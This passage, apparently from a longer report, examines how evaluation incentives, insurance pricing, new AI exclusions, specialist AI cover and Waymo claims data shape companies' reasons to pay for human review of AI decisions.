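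Results like these don't prove that the penalty caused the change, since Google may have had other reasons to reduce mistakes. Kalai and colleagues also warn that adding a few special tests won't be enough while the best-known ones still reward guessing. A penalty helps only if a model can identify its doubtful answers.

### Whether users want to hear "I don't know"

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that users would abandon a chatbot that declined to answer 30% of their questions. If so, a developer that trained its models to decline questions would lose customers to one that didn't.

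Some evidence supports this view. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who rate answers for training tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty. But users can benefit from answers they like less. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, about 400 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI system. When the system said it wasn't sure, people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, but more of their final answers were right.

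The 30% figure may also exaggerate how often a cautious chatbot would abstain. SimpleQA uses questions chosen because models found them difficult, so even a model that declines half of them might rarely decline an everyday request. A chatbot could also give a partial answer or suggest where to look. In a survey that Zendesk commissioned, 84% of consumers said human help should always be available, which suggests that many customer service users would accept a handoff, although they may act differently when they have to wait.

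Business customers have more reason to pay for caution, because they can measure mistakes across thousands of cases. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI has begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request. If those contracts pay nothing for a handoff and deduct nothing for a mistake, they will reward guessing just as the tests do. If a buyer could detect every wrong answer and deducted three times the fee for each, OpenAI would have a reason to hand over any case its model was less than 75% likely to get right.

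## Insurance against AI errors

Companies can pay an insurer to bear some of the loss from their AI's mistakes. Insurance lowers a company's share of the error loss (k in the cost model), so an insured company has less reason to pay for human review. The insurer could counter this by charging less when people check more of the doubtful cases. For most uses of AI, though, insurers have too little data to know what a review is worth, and many have prepared to exclude AI losses. They have far more data on driving, where they can compare automated cars with human drivers using ordinary crash claims.

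### When a lower premium covers the wages

To set a premium, an insurer estimates how many claims a customer will make in a year (the frequency) and the average cost of each (the severity), and multiplies the two. It then adds its expenses and a margin in case claims are higher than expected.

Suppose an AI system decides 100,000 cases a year, and without human review the insurer expects ten claims averaging $20,000 each. Its expenses are $50,000 and its margin is 30% of expected claims. A review costs $6. Checking the 5,000 least certain cases prevents four claims, and checking the next 10,000 prevents only one more. (All these figures are invented.)

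| | No review | 5,000 cases reviewed | 15,000 cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $200,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Insurer's expenses | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Margin | $60,000 | $36,000 | $30,000 |
| Premium | $310,000 | $206,000 | $180,000 |
| Reviewers' wages | $0 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Premium plus wages | $310,000 | $236,000 | $270,000 |

The first 5,000 reviews cost $30,000 and could lower the premium by $104,000, so they pay for themselves if the insurer passes on at least 29% of that reduction. In general, a review pays for itself when:

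**g (1 + m) p S ≥ c**

Here p is how much the review lowers the chance of a claim, S is the severity, m is the margin as a share of expected claims, g is the share of the reduction that the insurer passes on, and c is the review cost. If the insurer passes on everything, each of the first 5,000 reviews is worth $20.80 and each of the next 10,000 is worth $2.60.

The insurer has to know that the reviews are happening, and the number of claims is a poor guide. Even without any review, there would be six or fewer claims in about one year in eight by chance. The insurer would need records of which cases people checked and how often they changed the result.

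Premiums also reflect only the losses that lead to claims. If only one in 50 misled customers seeks compensation, the insurer has no reason to charge the company less for protecting the other 49.

### Policies that don't mention AI

Insurers wrote most of today's business policies before generative AI became common. These policies neither include nor exclude it, which lawyers call "silent AI", as Lyons explains in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026). An insurer that hasn't considered AI when setting a premium can't offer a discount to customers who review the AI's decisions.

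Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research organisation, studied insurers' regulatory filings and concluded that most of the market still takes this approach, according to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings* (2026). They argue that silence leaves a payout possible but makes a dispute more likely.

Even without an exclusion, a company that uses a chatbot may have little cover for the chatbot's mistakes. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* explains that cyber policies typically don't pay for financial losses caused by false AI answers. Technology liability policies are meant for companies that supply AI, and product liability doesn't extend to software errors that cause only financial loss.

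### The new exclusions

Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions in January 2026. Jergler describes them in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, filed a much broader exclusion.

| Exclusion | What it removes |
|---|---|
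| ISO form CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation, if they arise out of generative AI |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | Only the personal and advertising injury |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage from products and completed work |
| W. R. Berkley's exclusion | Any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI |

State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to a report by The Information that the Washington think tank CSIS cites. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. It names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, among others.

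Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the AI exclusions. A lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes told Jergler that their use may not become clear until policies come up for renewal. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026).

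### Disputes over "arising out of"

Suppose an engineer uses a chatbot to help design a ladder, checks the calculations and approves them. The ladder collapses and injures someone. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, and the manufacturer that it arose out of the engineer's decision. Courts in many American states read "arose out of" as requiring only a loose causal connection, which would help the insurer. But they also tend to interpret unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour.

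The terms of insurance for AI errors would affect the value of human review. If an engineer's approval keeps the loss insured, even a careless signature might be worth paying for, as in health insurance. If any involvement of AI removes the cover, careful review still prevents accidents but doesn't preserve the insurance.

Courts may also have to decide which software ISO's definition covers. Lyons reports that it includes systems that are trained on data and can create "content or responses". A camera system that accepts or rejects parts on a production line creates no text or images, but a court might consider each accept-or-reject decision a response.

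Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They counted 39 threats for Berkley's exclusion but only three as clearly within the ISO wording, though they warn that a broad reading of "arising out of" in the ISO wording could include many more. Berkley's exclusion also applies when AI use is only alleged, so a weak accusation in a lawsuit could threaten a company's cover.

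### Insurance sold specifically for AI

A small group of firms sells cover that names AI errors. The table summarises how CSIS and Leung and colleagues describe four of them.

| Seller | What triggers payment | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system misses an agreed target for accuracy or errors | 2018 |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false or inaccurate output, or breaches of regulations | April 2025 |
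| AIUC | Failures of AI agents, with cover tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard | July 2025 |
| Testudo | A legal claim over generative AI, made while the policy is in force | January 2026 |

Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. This information comes largely from the sellers' public statements. Leung and colleagues recorded what insurers say they cover, because the contracts are generally not public, and they stress that a stricter test would show much less cover.

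Munich Re's product backs the guarantees AI vendors give their customers. Such a guarantee can encourage deferral, unlike the chatbot fees that vendors earn only when no human takes over. In the earlier batch of 1,000 cases, the AI would be right 96.5% of the time if it decided every case, but 98.6% of the time on the 800 it would keep at a threshold of 0.95. A vendor that guaranteed 98% accuracy on the cases its AI decides could therefore meet the target by passing the other 200 to the customer's staff. If the customer pays those reviewers, the vendor may defer too much, so the guarantee should also set a minimum share of cases that the AI must decide.

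Some underwriters, the people who decide whether to offer cover and at what price, ask about oversight. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer, ask structured questions about how a company governs its AI. Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance. But respondents to a 2025 survey of 144 participants in Lloyd's, the London insurance market, said underwriters collected little data on customers' use of AI.

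CSIS gives coverage limits for these products but no premiums, and it does not report what discount, if any, a company gets for human review. The closest evidence on price is a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for policies that explicitly covered generative AI. That suggests demand, but insurers still have to estimate whether the extra 10% would cover the extra claims.

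### 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits

Romanosky and Robinson examined two public databases and found little to help with such an estimate. Of 713 incidents involving generative AI, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or audio of real people. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

The remaining 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits range from leaked data to discrimination, and only some involve a company's AI making a wrong decision. The insurance journalist Matthew Sellers (2026) writes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that deploy AI "barely register" in the data.

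Even a longer list would not be enough to calculate an error rate, because incident databases don't record how many decisions went right. Ten wrongful refusals would indicate a serious problem among 1,000 automated decisions but a very reliable system among ten million. Many victims also never find out that AI was involved.

Allianz Commercial says most insurers can't yet track AI-related claims, which they file under cyber, product liability or company directors' liability (Hinton, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, 2026). Businesses ranked AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, yet it is not among the top 20 causes of loss in claims data. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's AI claims centre, calls the confirmed losses "just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but this is hard to test without better records.

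Severity is no easier to estimate. The losses CSIS lists range from Air Canada's C$812 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, but not all of them came from chatbot mistakes. The Anthropic case concerned pirated books used in training, and a $25 million theft from the engineering firm Arup was a deepfake fraud, although CSIS attributes every loss on its list to AI generating false content. The range for ordinary chatbot mistakes is probably much narrower, but an insurer has few examples to calculate it from.

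### Waymo's crash claims

Motor insurers have far better data, because they know roughly how many miles people drive and what their crashes cost. Researchers from Waymo and Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, used such data to compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. They counted third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks payment for damage or injury caused by a car. Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage, and Swiss Re supplied claims for private cars from the same postal areas.

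The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Waymo had three property claims, or 0.78 per million miles, compared with 3.26 per million for human drivers, and no injury claims. The second study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison included only newer cars with modern safety features.

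Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but the reductions are so large that errors in the method are unlikely to explain them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises the first study for relying on estimates of how far the insured drivers travelled. If they had driven 20% further than estimated, the reduction in property claims would fall only from 76% to 71%. Small numbers of claims are a bigger problem for the injury results. In the second study, Waymo had two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected at the human rate. If Waymo had been unlucky and had seven, the reduction would still have been 73%.

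Claim counts can also differ from crash counts. Waymo's cameras record what happened, which may discourage people with weak cases from claiming. When Waymo researchers instead compared police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles, they found smaller reductions of 55% for all crashes and 80% for those with injuries. Those counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

An actuary can allow for limited data by averaging a customer's own record with that of a wider group, a method called credibility weighting. The second study's figures imply about 0.36 property claims per million miles for Waymo and 3.1 for human drivers. If an insurer gave Waymo's record a weight of 80%, it would price for 0.9 claims per million miles, two and a half times Waymo's own rate. As Waymo drives more miles, the weight should rise and the premium should fall. An insurer would have reason to lower the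 weight again when the cars began driving in snow or on unfamiliar kinds of road.

### Cheaper miles with the software on

Private drivers can already get a discount for using automation. In January 2026 Lemonade began offering Tesla owners in Arizona about 50% off its per-mile rate while Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, is on. It planned to add Oregon in February, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). It later expanded to Colorado. Lemonade uses data from the car to tell which miles the software drove and which the owner drove, according to Claims Journal's *Lemonade Launching Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026). Traditional insurers have mostly charged the same for both, according to Insurance Business' *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*.

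The discount applies only to the per-mile part of the bill. According to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026*, pay-per-mile customers pay a monthly base rate plus, typically, a few cents per mile. With a $60 base rate and a charge of six cents per mile (invented figures), someone who drives 1,000 miles a month would pay $120. Using the software for half of those miles would reduce the bill to $105.

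Lemonade says its data show a significantly lower risk when the driving software is on. But the driver must still supervise, so the data don't show how safe the car would be without a human watching. Owners may also use the software mainly on easier roads, where they would have crashed less anyway. A discount for every automated mile rewards drivers for switching the software on, but to reward them for supervising it, the insurer would also have to measure their attention.

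### Many claims from one fault

Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles by February 2026, enough to estimate how often they have ordinary crashes. Mileage is much less useful for estimating the chance that one faulty software update will cause hundreds of crashes in a day. The number of updates matters more for that estimate. If a company had released 60 updates without such a disaster, the chance of one could still be as high as 5% per update, at the usual 95% confidence level.

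Insurers rely on losses being mostly independent, so that premiums from most customers can pay the claims of a few. Many companies now use the same few AI models, so one defect could affect them all. Leung and colleagues consider this shared risk the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI, and found no product that covers the combined losses.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million in a year is below 0.2%. If all the companies use the same model, and it fails for all of them or none, the insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion.

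The insurer needs money in reserve for that year. If investors want an 8% annual return on the money they commit, backing $1 billion of losses costs $80 million a year, or $80,000 per customer. Backing $20 million costs $1,600 per customer. The expected claim is $10,000 per customer in both cases, which brings the totals to $90,000 and $11,600, so the shared model makes the insurance nearly eight times as expensive.

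Human review helps less with such failures than with ordinary mistakes. Reviewers can catch them if they notice the pattern early, but a fault that triggers requests for help from thousands of systems at once could overwhelm the reviewers, as the San Francisco blackout did. An insurer that bases premiums on average claims would therefore overestimate how much a review team reduces the worst losses.

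CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop for catastrophic AI losses, like the ones for terrorism and nuclear accidents. Taxpayers would then bear some of the risk, and companies would have less reason to avoid the model everyone else uses.

### Less care once insured

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. In the first example, the company's reviewers cost $30,000 in wages and prevent $80,000 of claims. If the company were fully insured and its premium didn't depend on review, it would save $30,000 by dismissing the reviewers, and the insurer would pay the extra $80,000 in claims. An insurer that expected this would charge every customer as if it had no reviewers, including those that kept them.

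The usual remedy is a deductible, the part of each claim that the customer pays. The reviews prevent four claims, so with a deductible of $7,500 per claim they would save the company $30,000, which is what they cost. A higher deductible would give the company a reason to keep the reviews even without a discount. Deductibles work best for frequent, moderate losses. If one claim could reach $10 million, a $7,500 deductible would give the company almost no reason to prevent it.

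An insurer could instead make human review a condition of cover, but it would have to make sure reviewers actually check the AI's work. Auditing a sample of the reviewed cases would help, though the insurer would have to add the cost to the premium.

### Where value goes when checking is scarce

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the ability to bear such risks will become more valuable as AI improves. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. AI can therefore produce more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

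Suppose a person charges $100 for a report, while an AI system produces one for $1 but its mistakes cause an average of $80 in losses. An expert can find all the mistakes for $60. The best choice overall is to use the AI and pay the expert, for a total of $61. But a company that bears only a quarter of the losses expects them to cost it $20, so it uses the AI and skips the check. Making the AI free would save the company another dollar but wouldn't change its decision.

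The paper's model has the same logic. A company chooses its checking budget to minimise the cost of checking plus the losses it must pay for:

**C(B) + ℓ (1 − τ)(1 − s) A**

C(B) is the cost of a checking budget B, A is the amount of work the AI does, s is the share of that work people can verify with that budget, and τ measures how well the AI's unchecked work matches what people want. The price the company pays for unverified failures, ℓ, plays much the same role as k L in the cost model. If ℓ falls towards zero, so does the amount of checking.

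Catalini and colleagues expect successful AI companies to sell guaranteed results, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". These companies would need enough money to pay for failures, and good records of past mistakes to make checking cheaper. In the example, a firm that could check a report for $30 could sell it with a guarantee for $45 at a profit, while a rival whose checks cost $60 could not. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) summarises the advice to investors, which is to value firms on their ability to absorb risk and stand behind results.

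The argument is theoretical, and its main assumption doesn't fit every kind of work. For example, Waymo needs only about 70 remote agents on duty for thousands of cars. The paper acknowledges that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce. It also warns that using one AI to check another can create false confidence if both make the same mistakes. Insurers face the same problem when many customers share a model.

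The new exclusions are mixed evidence on whether the ability to underwrite AI is becoming highly valuable. Many insurers are preparing to leave the business, though one might expect them to compete for it if that ability were so valuable. But the paper predicts high returns only for those who can verify results cheaply. Munich Re can test a system before insuring it, while a general insurer that can't see how its customers use AI has no such advantage. The specialist insurers' profits or losses over several years would be better evidence.

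Exclusions could also lead to more human review. They return the loss to the company using the AI, which often can't recover much from the model's developer. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, generally limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A company that loses its silent cover therefore has more reason to check doubtful cases than it had under a flat premium. As with liable drivers, this works only up to the amount the company can afford to pay, and if a small firm goes bankrupt, its victims could be left without compensation.

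*Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. It predicts that dedicated cover will grow as cyber insurance did, from small beginnings to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. According to CSIS, that market took about 20 years to mature, and its growth did little to improve security. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and that their security requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced. If AI insurers compete in the same way, a company could easily buy cover but get no discount for having people check its AI's doubtful decisions.
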